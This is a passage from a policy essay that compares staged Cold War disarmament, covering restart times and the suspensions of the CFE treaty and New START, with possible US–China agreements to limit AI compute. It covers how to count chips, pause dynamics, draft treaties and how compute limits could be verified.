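The Soviet government preferred a fixed timetable. In June 1961 Zorin asked why the Americans, if they would accept a time limit for each measure, could not add the limits up and set one for the whole programme. McCloy answered in September that governments needed a chance to examine progress at each stage. The Soviet draft treaty of March 1962 provided for a review and a report at the end of the first stage, but not for a vote on whether to begin the second.

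The Soviet Union could see the August amendment as a way for the United States to make its 30 per cent cut, vote against going further and keep its nuclear lead indefinitely. The requirement for every militarily significant state to join made this easier, because China could hold up the second stage by staying out. The United States could answer that a fixed timetable would force it to keep disarming even if it had evidence of Soviet cheating.

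Removing the vote would not really have solved the Soviet problem. A government that believes its rival is cheating will probably stop its own cuts whatever the treaty requires. A vote lets it stop without breaking or leaving the treaty. But it also lets a government that likes its present position stop for no good reason.

The amendment tried to limit this by telling the council to judge "in the light of specified criteria", though it did not list them. A criterion such as "inspectors have counted the destroyed missiles at every depot" would be hard to dispute, while one such as "the parties have shown good faith" would let either power refuse whenever it wanted. The Joint Chiefs wanted something closer to the good-faith criterion. They regarded the first phase as a trial period in which the Soviet Union would have to prove its good faith, and thought international tensions should also fall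 before the United States went much further.

### Restart time and the danger of a halt

A halt in disarmament can give one side an advantage even if both have made exactly the cuts they promised. Whether it does depends on restart time, the time each party would need to rebuild or reactivate what it gave up.

Suppose A and B have each cut from 1,000 missiles to 400 when the agreement collapses. A can start building again after three months and B after 18, and each can then produce 20 missiles a month. After 18 months, A has 700 missiles and B still has 400. If they had each cut to 100 before the collapse, A would have 400 to B's 100 after the same 18 months. A could then aim four missiles at each of B's, and only about six of B's would survive. A schedule that looks balanced at every stage can therefore fail Principle 5 if disarmament stops partway.

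The Joint Chiefs of Staff made this argument about the Foster plan, which allowed parties to withdraw. They thought the United States would have to carry out the agreement in good faith, because public pressure and the need to ask for money would keep it from preparing seriously for a breakdown. They believed the Soviet Union could prepare in secret and leave at the best moment. They also thought the United States would need much longer to produce strategic weapons, and that in the worst case the Soviet Union might attack while it had a clear lead.

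The test moratorium gave them some evidence. The Soviet Union carried out dozens of tests in the autumn of 1961, which it must have been preparing for months. The United States began testing underground within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

Their claim about missile production is less certain. They gave no figures for either country, and American factories were soon producing missiles quickly. The United States put 800 Minuteman missiles into service between late 1962 and mid-1965. But those production lines were already running, and a country that had closed its lines for several years would have needed longer.

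Under the American outline, the parties would stop producing the main weapons, except for spare parts, by the start of the second stage, but would not have to dismantle their remaining weapons factories until the third. If the agreement failed during the second stage, a government that had maintained its idle factories and kept its engineers together could restart production well before one that had not. An amendment of 6 August 1962 prohibited the parties from expanding weapons factories during the first stage and from producing new types of weapon. This would stop a country from secretly building extra capacity to restart faster, but would preserve any lead the country had at the beginning.

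If one country could restart missile production sooner than the other, a treaty could require it to dismantle more of its machinery. In the example, A would dismantle enough that it too needs 18 months to restart. Inspectors would then have to check factories and tools as well as missiles. The treaty could instead let B keep 300 extra missiles, the number A could build during its 15-month head start, but B would then have a large advantage on the day of the halt.

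Disarmament cannot remove the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons. According to *Lessons Learned* (Sliwon, 2015), diplomats recognised this in the early nuclear period. Even in a world without nuclear weapons, some countries could build them sooner than others.

### Russia's suspensions

Russia has suspended two arms treaties while formally remaining a party to them. One of these, the CFE treaty, was meant to make surprise attacks and large offensives harder (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 2022). Its reductions ended in 1995, and in 1999 the parties signed a revised version that replaced the limits on the two old alliances with limits on individual states.

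The revised treaty never came into force because each side waited for the other. NATO governments would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, which they said it had promised to do. Russia denied any legal connection between the two and complained that NATO was expanding while the original treaty's limits stayed in place. In December 2007 Russia stopped exchanging data and accepting inspections. It also said that those limits no longer bound it, but that it had no current plans for a build-up. The original treaty allowed withdrawal with 150 days' notice but had no procedure for suspension.

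The NATO members continued to send Russia information about their own forces for almost four years, so Russia learned more about them than they learned about Russia. The Americans had feared this kind of unequal access in 1961. In November 2011 the United States and its allies stopped sending the data. Russia left the treaty in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended it.

Russia suspended New START in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It said it would respect the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads but would no longer accept inspections or exchange data. Inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Putin argued that the United States could not expect to visit Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine attack them. The United States denied that the war justified the suspension, and later that year withheld its own data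 and refused Russian inspections.

This was close to Zorin's position of 1961, since Russia accepted a limit on its retained weapons but not the inspections needed to check it. The immediate danger was small because both forces were large. If Russia had secretly put one more warhead on each of 50 missiles, its total would have risen by about 3 per cent. Under a limit of 100 warheads, those 50 extra warheads would have increased its force by half.

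## Listing and measuring unlike AI assets

Negotiators in Geneva and Vienna disagreed about figures, but they knew they had to count missiles, tanks and soldiers. The United States and China have no such list for artificial intelligence. They would need one to limit it together, because each would fear falling behind along the way. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that democracies can slow their AI development only as far as American companies' lead over Chinese ones allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large that lead has to be and getting no clear answer.

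### What each side would have to declare

An AI model consists mainly of its model weights, the numbers a developer sets by training it. Training takes compute, the computing power of thousands of specialised chips, as well as data, electricity and people who know the methods. Running the finished model also takes chips. The table lists the assets a negotiator would have to consider and roughly how long each would take to restore.

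| Asset | Can inspectors count it? | Can outsiders see it? | Can a state put it out of use? | Can someone copy it? | Time to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes | Only in large groups, by their buildings and power use | Yes, by storing or destroying them | No | Weeks from storage, months or years from new production |
| Data centres | Yes | Yes, by satellite | Yes, by cutting the power | No | Days if intact, about two years if new |
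| Chip factories | Yes, but output is harder | The buildings, but not the output | Yes, by removing machines | Only over years | Years without the machines |
| Electric power | Yes | Yes | Yes, by disconnecting a site | No | Hours to reconnect, years for a new power station |
| Model weights | No, since copies may be anywhere | Only if the owner publishes them | Only by deleting every copy | Yes, within hours | Hours from a copy, months by retraining |
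| Training methods | No | Only what researchers publish | No | Yes | None |
| Researchers | Roughly | Partly, through papers and job records | By moving them to other work | No | Weeks |
| Data | By amount, but not by usefulness | Public data only | Only by deleting every copy | Yes | Hours from a copy |
| Military and intelligence systems | The equipment, but not the software | Some of the equipment | The equipment | The software | Hours for software, months or more for equipment |

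Data centres are the easiest AI assets to watch from outside. *Huawei Horinger*, a profile by the private research organisation Epoch AI, follows a site in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. Epoch AI's analysts judged that a building was operating partly because its cooling fans appeared to be moving in satellite images. By August 2026 they estimated that the site's chips had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

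Satellite images did not show the chips, so Epoch AI estimated their number from the cooling equipment, company statements and a report that about 76 per cent of the area's racks were in use. If all its racks were in use, the site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger site in the same region, but says only that its chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

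Chip-making capacity is harder to assign to a country. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in AI data centres. A negotiator would have to decide whether that company's factories count as American. China's production also relies partly on imported parts. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the AI chips that Huawei, China's leading designer, makes in 2026 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

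A country can also restore its stock of chips by importing them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that a single change in export rules could let China import up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of China's own output for the year.

Researchers are easier to count than methods, but they can change countries. Qian cites a study of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin make up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States. A treaty that counted researchers by origin would credit them to China.

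Qian also doubts that China leads in data. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, so companies in both countries do their initial training largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Recent gains have come more from later training on specialised data, which Chinese companies still buy.

Systems already in military use matter most under Principle 5 and are among the hardest to list. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American programme that uses AI to sort incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. The Defense Department also plans to link it to nuclear command. Much of such a system's value lies in its software, which inspectors cannot count the way they count missiles in silos.

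### The American and Chinese positions in 2026

Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI. Its *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips have gone since 2022. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports figures from Stanford University.

| Measure | United States | China | Source | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
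| Share of world AI compute supplied since 2022 | 72 per cent | About 10 per cent | Epoch AI | Smuggling and poor Chinese data |
| AI chip output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | Epoch AI | Huawei's output could be up to 6 per cent of Nvidia's |
| Lag of the best models | None | Seven months on average since 2023 | Epoch AI | The lag has varied from four to 14 months |
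| Notable models | 50 | 30 | Caixin Global | Depends on what counts as notable |
| Electricity generated | About half of China's | About twice the American total | Qian | The total does not show how much AI can use |

China is ahead in electricity, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two thirds of it. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips but cannot replace the chips it lacks.

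China's total compute is uncertain partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, for a total near 2 million. The total would be about 1.6 million with the low smuggling estimate and about 2.9 million with the high one. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their data on Chinese computing as a lower bound because so much of it is hidden.

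ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted the supply of chips, including estimated access to Western computers, and reached about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who had not seen this figure estimated 2.8 million from the demand for AI services. The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second estimate assumes that 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment, and ChinaTalk gives a plausible range of 10 to 30 per cent. The total would be 5.6 million at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent.

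Chinese reports often measure computing power in exaflops, or billions of billions of calculations a second. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* gives an industry forecast of 2,576.5 exaflops for the year. An H100 can do about twice as many calculations a second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit precision. The forecast therefore equals about 2.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit calculations, or 1.3 million if it refers to 8-bit. A treaty limit in exaflops would have to specify the precision.

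It would also have to specify whether a country's compute means the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own or the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership and notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, for example, might count as China's under one definition but not another.

China's openly released models raise a similar problem. Anyone can download their weights, and *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) notes that Chinese companies favour this kind of release. Since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best open models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The American armed forces could run an open Chinese model too, so counting it only as a Chinese asset would make little sense.

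### Units that measure inputs

A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak number of calculations per second divided by an H100's. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H100, so two of them count as about one H100.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and Huawei 1.5 million, a ratio of about 4 to 1. Converting the chips to H100-equivalents raises the ratio to about 26 to 1. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that uses Epoch AI's data, reports that China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips from 2022 to mid-2026 but less than 10 per cent of the computing power.

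The unit leaves out memory, much as a launcher count leaves out warheads. Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as many 4-bit calculations a second as the Ascend 950DT, but it reads data from memory only twice as fast. If the two countries exchanged cuts in these chips, the United States could ask for seven Ascends for each B300 based on calculation speed, while China could offer two based on memory speed. Memory speed matters especially when a model is answering users, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly.

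Software can shift the comparison the other way. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as full of bugs and poorly documented, so the chips probably achieve less than their rated speed suggests.

Newer chips can also change how much work an H100-equivalent can do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in one year the world's 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, while its capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold. An average H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. A state could keep to a ceiling in H100-equivalents and still run many more agents by replacing its chips with newer ones.

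Training computation is the total number of calculations used to make one model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations. A thousand H100s running at half their peak speed could do that many in about 47 days, and the Horinger site could do them in 14 hours.

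A limit on training computation therefore restricts how large a model a state can train, but not how many chips it has or how many copies of the model it runs. It is like limiting the yield of each warhead without limiting the number of warheads.

### Units that measure results

A capability index scores the models themselves. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, so it can still compare models when the best ones score close to the maximum on some tests. Epoch AI finds that the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024.

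An index can rank countries, but it is a poor basis for percentage cuts. Caixin Global's report of near parity rests on a gap of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. According to Heffernan, this figure comes from a ranking based on users' judgments of the models' answers, in which the American model scored 1,503 points and the Chinese one 1,464. As with chess ratings, only the difference between the scores is meaningful. The 39-point difference implies that users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to both scores would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without any change in the models.

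Governments may also distrust each other's tests. In the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a commenter wrote that a less charitable reader of an American evaluation from May 2026 could say American models did best on tests that only the American government can run. That would give China a reason to want its own tests.

The length of the tasks a model can complete is easier to interpret. The research organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If model A reaches eight hours and model B reaches four, A can handle tasks twice as long. But most of these tasks involve software, so the result might be a poor guide to how well a model would plan a military operation.

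A lead in months measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the measured lead depends on the method, because companies release models at intervals and two models rarely have the same score. An analyst can compare the follower with the earlier leading model that scored just above it, the one that scored just below it, or a smooth trend line.

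The two methods can give very different results. In 2026, the average gap between the best open and closed models was 8 index points, which Epoch AI equates to four months. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. If a treaty required a follower to stay within six months of the leader, the open models would meet the requirement by Epoch AI's figure but not by the annual rate.

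A lead in months also does not show how long the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a follower six months behind that initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas. Once the leader stops, the follower learns less and less from it as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for China, but they show that two followers with the same lag can pose very different risks.

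### Why seven times the compute gives only a seven-month lead

The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, but its best models have been only about seven months ahead of China's. The American advantage would therefore look very large to supporters of a limit on inputs and modest to supporters of a limit on results.

Diminishing returns explain part of the difference. In Gan's model, the pace of progress is

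*φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^(1/2),

where *K* is a country's compute, *x* is the share it uses for research on capabilities and *φ*(*F*) is the help its researchers get from existing models. Because of the square root, four times the research compute only doubles the pace. If the United States and China used equal shares for research and had equally useful models, a compute advantage of 7.2 to 1 would make American research 2.7 times as fast. The square root is Gan's assumption, and the real returns could be higher or lower.

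The country that is behind can also learn from the leader. Heffernan cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, which would normally give it a 13-month lead. Distillation, in which one company trains its model on the answers of another company's model, reduces the lead to about six and a half months. American progress therefore also helps Chinese companies. China's embassy has called accusations of distillation against one of them unfounded.

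Better training methods let a developer get the same result with fewer calculations. Chan, who testified to a congressional committee in April 2026, said that Chinese companies work hard on efficiency because they have much less compute than their American rivals.

Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given result each year. If A freezes its stock at 1,000 chips for two years, those chips can then do what 4,000 could have done at the start. If B meanwhile cuts from 1,000 chips to 500, its remaining chips can do the work of 2,000. Both sides become more capable even though neither has added chips. If both sides instead keep 1,000 chips, but only A finds the better methods and keeps them secret, A gains a 4 to 1 advantage.

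A ceiling on chips would therefore have to fall over time to hold capability steady. Restrictions on research could slow this growth, but they would be much harder for inspectors to check than a count of chips.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

A state that destroys a missile needs a factory to replace it, but deleting model weights may achieve nothing. If a government deletes 999 of its 1,000 copies, it still has the whole model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so a state can keep its best model on a single hidden portable drive.

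Governments owned the missiles and tanks they counted in the Cold War, but five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. To reduce its stock, the US government would have to make private companies shut down chips that their customers were using. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI laboratories. An equal-percentage cut would therefore affect many civilian services, and the country that depended more on them would be harmed more.

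The military value of a model depends on what its owner does with it, which a capability index would not show. The same model could answer customers' questions or search an enemy's network for weaknesses. A state with the second-best model could gain more military value than a rival with the best one if it connected its model to its weapons and trained its officers to use it well.

A physical test cannot settle the matter either. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under the INF Treaty used neutron measurements to tell banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. They argue that there is no comparable method for detecting harmful AI behaviour in advance. Researchers can examine parts of a model's internal workings, but the results are not yet conclusive enough for experts to generally accept them.

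### The case for counting chips

Supporters of compute limits can accept all of this and still argue that chips should be the main unit. A state that copies its weights and keeps its researchers and their methods still needs chips to run the copies, test new ideas and train new models. Chips are also the scarcest of these assets and among the easiest to trace. Scher and colleagues stress that chips are expensive and specialised and that leading developers need thousands of them. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about half a million dollars.

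Large groups of chips tend to be in a limited number of places. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report, says China has 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each. Inspectors could visit that many sites and compare the chips there with sales and production records.

The smuggling estimates suggest that those records are not enough on their own, since hundreds of thousands of chips probably reached China despite American export controls. An agreement that allowed inspections inside Chinese data centres might do better, because the smugglers did not face such inspections.

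Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish between checking what known data centres do and finding hidden ones. They describe devices that could monitor chips without revealing a company's secrets, but warn that states could probably evade most of them until researchers have done much more work. Whistleblowers and interviews with staff could help sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

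Chips are probably the best main unit, because limiting them restricts what a state can do with most of its other AI assets. But a small hidden stock could still matter. If China had 2.8 million H100-equivalents, hiding 5,000 of them would conceal less than 0.2 per cent of its stock. At half their peak speed, those chips would need a little over nine days to do as many calculations as went into training DeepSeek-R1. At Horinger's rate of power use, they would draw about 10 megawatts, which might be hard to distinguish from the demand of an ordinary factory.

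## Drawing up and testing a staged AI schedule

Negotiators can use chips as a unit of account for AI, but a schedule also needs limits and an order in which they take effect. Researchers published several designs in 2025 and 2026. They mainly wanted to prevent a disaster that would harm everyone, so they focused less on which state would be ahead at each stage.

### A draft treaty in six stages

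In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, before researchers know how to do so safely. It would ban new training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, a quarter of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations, but not for smaller ones. Owners would have to keep any group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. States could keep using their existing models.

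The ban would take effect only in the fourth of six stages. In Stage One the two governments would make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets, and start tracking chips. In Stage Two they would set up secure channels, announce major training runs in advance and give each other confidential yearly lists of their data centres and most important AI systems. In Stage Three they would negotiate the limits and test inspection methods. Once the treaty was working, researchers would spend Stage Five on the safety problems, and states would build superintelligence in Stage Six.

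None of these stages has a deadline, and the draft has no rule about which state may be ahead at the end of each. These gaps matter most before Stage Four. The ban covers only new training, so each government would have a reason to finish the best model it could during the talks. The state with more chips could do more training in that time and would keep the resulting models.

From Stage Four, both states would face a common ceiling on each training run. Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American technological lead as a cost of the agreement. An American negotiator might see this loss as smaller, since the United States would still have the best existing models and far more chips to run them on, though it would lose the chance to extend its lead.

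The exit rules are stricter than those of the nuclear treaties. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over its large groups of chips and its chip-making machines or make them permanently unusable. A state that obeyed would have little left to restart with. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

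### A limit that rises in steps

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a similar limit on training and asks how it should end. The limit would rise in steps as AI became safer to develop. Finke recommends that the agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

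A party could also leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke based the four months on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far. The worry was that a country outside the agreement might suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up with the members, who would need time to stay ahead.

The proposal therefore deals with relative advantage mainly between members and outsiders. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones but does not work out how each rise in the limit would change that lead. A higher limit helps only a state with enough chips to use it, so a schedule for lifting limits needs the same test as one for imposing them. The fixed term has a related weakness. As Finke notes, companies that expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to speed up, and the state with the larger industry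 could prepare more.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan deals with relative advantage more directly, using a model in which a leader and a follower both stop improving their AI. As long as both comply, the follower stays six months behind, so the pause preserves the gap much as an equal-percentage cut preserves a ratio. The danger is that one of them secretly resumes development.

AI capability stays fixed during the pause, but both countries keep adding chips for their customers and for safety research, and total compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts late in the pause therefore has more chips than one that starts early, and closes the same gap sooner. At the beginning of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Two years later it would need less than six, and the leader would have to discover the programme and respond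 within that time.

Monitoring therefore has to improve as the pause goes on. Gan gives a country 2.5 points if both sides keep the pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and succeeds, and 1.0 if there is an open race, which is also the result if the other side discovers the advance in time. If the chance of timely discovery is *q*, cheating is worth 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*), which falls to 2.5 when *q* is about 32 per cent. A fairly modest chance of discovery is enough to deter the follower, but inspectors have fewer and fewer months to achieve it.

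| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Longest average time inspectors can take to find a secret programme | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

Better monitoring costs more. In the example, both countries would rather race than pay for inspectors who would detect cheating in less than 18 months on average, so the pause can hold only until month 18.9.

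Gan tests two improvements separately. If both countries also do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it, the pause is worth more to each of them and can hold until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can hold until month 31.8. Only about four of the planned 36 months then remain, too few for a secret programme to catch up before development restarts. If monitoring costs twice as much, the two countries never reach an agreement.

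The dates depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan chose the points for illustration and fixed the follower's time to respond to a secret advance by the leader at 12 months throughout. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, the pause may last only until month 12.4. He also gave each country an equal chance of control in an open race, although the follower starts behind. If the leader instead has a 60 per cent chance, the follower gains less from the pause, which then holds for only 2.9 months.

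Another assumption is that the follower makes a decisive gain by overtaking the paused leader, even briefly. In the model, the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the final level of capability before the follower. The advance is worth 3.2 points only if a government could use a temporary lead, for example in a war.

Growing compute is enough on its own to shorten the response time. A treaty that paused research and also stopped both countries from adding chips would prevent this, but it would hurt their customers much more than a pause in research alone.

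### An invented case

These proposals limit training rather than the total number of chips a state may own. To see what cuts in chips would do, suppose state A has 10 million H100-equivalents, state B has 3 million, and A's models are seven months ahead of B's. A frontier training run, one that produces a model as good as the best, needs 2.5 million chips for three months, and no run may last longer. A can make 500,000 chips a month and B can make 50,000. Both destroy the chips they give up.

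| Schedule | Chips (A and B) | Chip ratio | Who can train? | A's model lead | Time to regain the ability to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 10 million and 3 million | 3.3 to 1 | Both | Could go either way | Neither has lost it |
| 30 per cent cut | 7 million and 2.1 million | 3.3 to 1 | Only A | Likely to grow | B needs 8 months |
| Common ceiling of 2 million | 2 million each | 1 to 1 | Neither | Stays at seven months | A needs 1 month, B needs 10 |

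The 30 per cent cut preserves the ratio between A and B, so it passes the strictest reading of Principle 5. But it takes B below 2.5 million and leaves A well above, so A can keep improving its models while B can only learn from what A releases. Equal percentage cuts in missiles had the same fault, because they left only the smaller side with too few missiles that would survive an attack.

Under the common ceiling, A destroys eight chips for every one that B destroys. A can no longer train models or run three times as many copies of them as B. A's government would probably call that a gain for B. B would object to A keeping its weights, because with equal chips A's copies would still be better and the treaty would stop B from catching up. B would also worry that if the treaty collapsed, A could resume training nine months before B.

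If the surplus chips were stored, both states could restart them within weeks. But A would have 8 million in storage and B only 1 million, so the old ratio would quickly return if the agreement collapsed.

A long notice period could protect B better. Suppose B may start building chips as soon as A announces that it is leaving, while A must wait until the notice expires. With the four months that Finke recommends, A could train after five months and B after ten. With 12 months' notice, B would be ready three months before A.

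### Adding factories and models to the bargain

A package could also limit chip factories. If A cut its output to 50,000 chips a month and removed the machines that made the rest, each state would need ten months to restart. The two would have equal numbers of chips and neither could train models, so the only remaining advantage would be the existing lead in models.

A cannot convincingly give up that lead by deleting weights, because it could keep a copy. It could give the weights to B, but this would make B more capable, even though the agreement is meant to promote restraint. The alternative is to let A keep its lead and compensate B in chips.

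Better models speed up research. By Gan's formula, with his numbers, a country that starts six months ahead would progress about 14 per cent faster than a rival with the same compute. Since progress depends on the square root of compute, the rival would need 31 per cent more chips to keep pace. To offset A's lead, the treaty could therefore cut A to about 1.5 million chips while B kept 2 million. But A would then be 970,000 chips short of a training run, and making 50,000 a month, it would need more than 19 months to restart. To restore the balance, the treaty would have to let A make about 97,000 a month.

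This estimate covers only how fast each state could do research after a collapse. It leaves out what A's better models could do for A's armed forces in the meantime, which may matter more to B.

The order of the cuts can create an advantage too. If both states completed the same share of their required cuts at each stage, as under the CFE treaty, A would have 6 million chips and B 2.5 million at the halfway point. Three quarters of the way through, A would have 4 million and B 2.25 million, and only A could train if the agreement collapsed. The following schedule avoids that.

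| Deadline | A's chips | B's chips | Who could train if the agreement collapsed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 million | 3 million | Both |
| 12 months | 6 million | 2.5 million | Both |
| 18 months | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Both |
| 24 months | 2 million | 2 million | Neither, until it had made more chips |

On the first day, both states would have to stop adding chips, because A's factories could otherwise replace 3 million every six months. The states would use the first six months to register what they have.

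Between months 12 and 18, A gives up 3.5 million chips and B gives up none. B would have to make some other concession, perhaps opening all its remaining data centres to inspectors before A begins. In the last six months, both states must go below 2.5 million chips on the same day. Otherwise the slower one would briefly be the only state able to train.

### A round of divide-and-choose

The two states could avoid having to agree on what their assets are worth if each valued its own assets and chose the other's cuts. Suppose A gives its chips 60 points and its factories 40, while B gives its chips 80 and its factories 20. Each state may then choose ten points' worth of the other's assets to cut.

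B would value A's chips and factories at 50 points each, so it gains more by using its ten points on the factories. It removes a quarter of them, which cuts A's output to 375,000 chips a month. A would value B's chips at 90 points and its factories at 10, so it removes an eighth of B's chips, leaving B with 2.625 million. Each government thinks it has taken more than it lost, and both can still train AI models.

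If they repeat the round with the same values, B drops to about 2.3 million chips and can no longer train, while A still has all 10 million. Every chip counts equally in the points, but B needs at least 2.5 million to train. B could protect itself by listing 2.5 million chips as a single package with a very high value, or the states could exclude those chips from the bargaining, as Lewis proposed for a minimum nuclear force.

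Model weights should stay off the list altogether, because B could spend its whole turn on them while A kept a hidden copy.

### What chip monitoring would have to show

During the first six months, inspectors would have to show that the register is complete. Scher and colleagues set each registration deadline slightly shorter than the time a group of chips would need to break the training limit of 10^24 calculations. A thousand H100s could reach the limit in about 12 days, so their owner must register them within ten. A hundred would need 117 days, so their deadline is 100 days. Sixteen would need two years, and the draft does not cover smaller groups.

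Satellite images and electricity use can reveal groups of 10,000 chips or more. To find smaller groups, inspectors would depend on sales records, visits and informants. In the invented case, they could probably tolerate missing a few thousand chips at this point, because that is a small fraction of a stock of 3 million or 10 million.

From month 6, inspectors would also have to watch the destruction of the surplus chips and check that no others had left the registered sites, much as inspectors did under the INF Treaty. They would need access to the chip factories as well, to confirm that neither state was replacing the chips it had destroyed.

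The last stage is much harder to monitor, because the ceiling of 2 million chips works only if no training run lasts longer than three months. With that many chips, a state could finish a frontier run in three months and three weeks, so inspectors have to know what the chips are doing. The 2025 draft's limit of 10^24 calculations would require even more from inspectors, because at the speeds the draft assumes, 2 million chips could reach it in about eight minutes.

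Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors might check which programs a data centre had run. The owner would declare the programs, and inspectors would repeat a sample of that work on separate computers that both sides trusted and compare the results. Power meters and other sensors would show how much work the chips had done in total. If the declared work did not add up to that total, the owner might be hiding a training run.

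Engineers have not solved all the problems with these methods. Under Principle 4, the two states should not start the last six months of the schedule until the methods work.

The two states would also expose different secrets. B would reveal how many chips it really has and where they are. A would let inspectors near its model weights, and anyone who copied them could end its lead within hours. Monitoring devices outside the chips might protect the weights better than inspectors with access to the computers. B might not trust security features that A's companies had built into the chips.

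Once states had cut their stocks to the ceiling, inspectors would have to rule out much smaller hidden stocks than at the start. Half a million hidden chips would be 5 per cent of what A had at the start but a quarter of what it could legally keep. With those chips alone, a state could complete a frontier run in 15 months.

Better training methods would shorten that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a hidden run that began a year later would take five months. The legal stocks would become a problem even sooner, since within two and a half months 2 million chips could do what 2.5 million did before. The 2025 draft would slow these improvements by restricting research. It would check compliance partly through interviews, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary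 skills.

### When the danger is shared

Scher and colleagues hold roughly that if nobody can control a superintelligence, it does not matter much which state builds one. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments act. By that reasoning, A's seven-month lead only brings it closer to disaster, and B's complaint about A's weights is a poor reason to delay an agreement.

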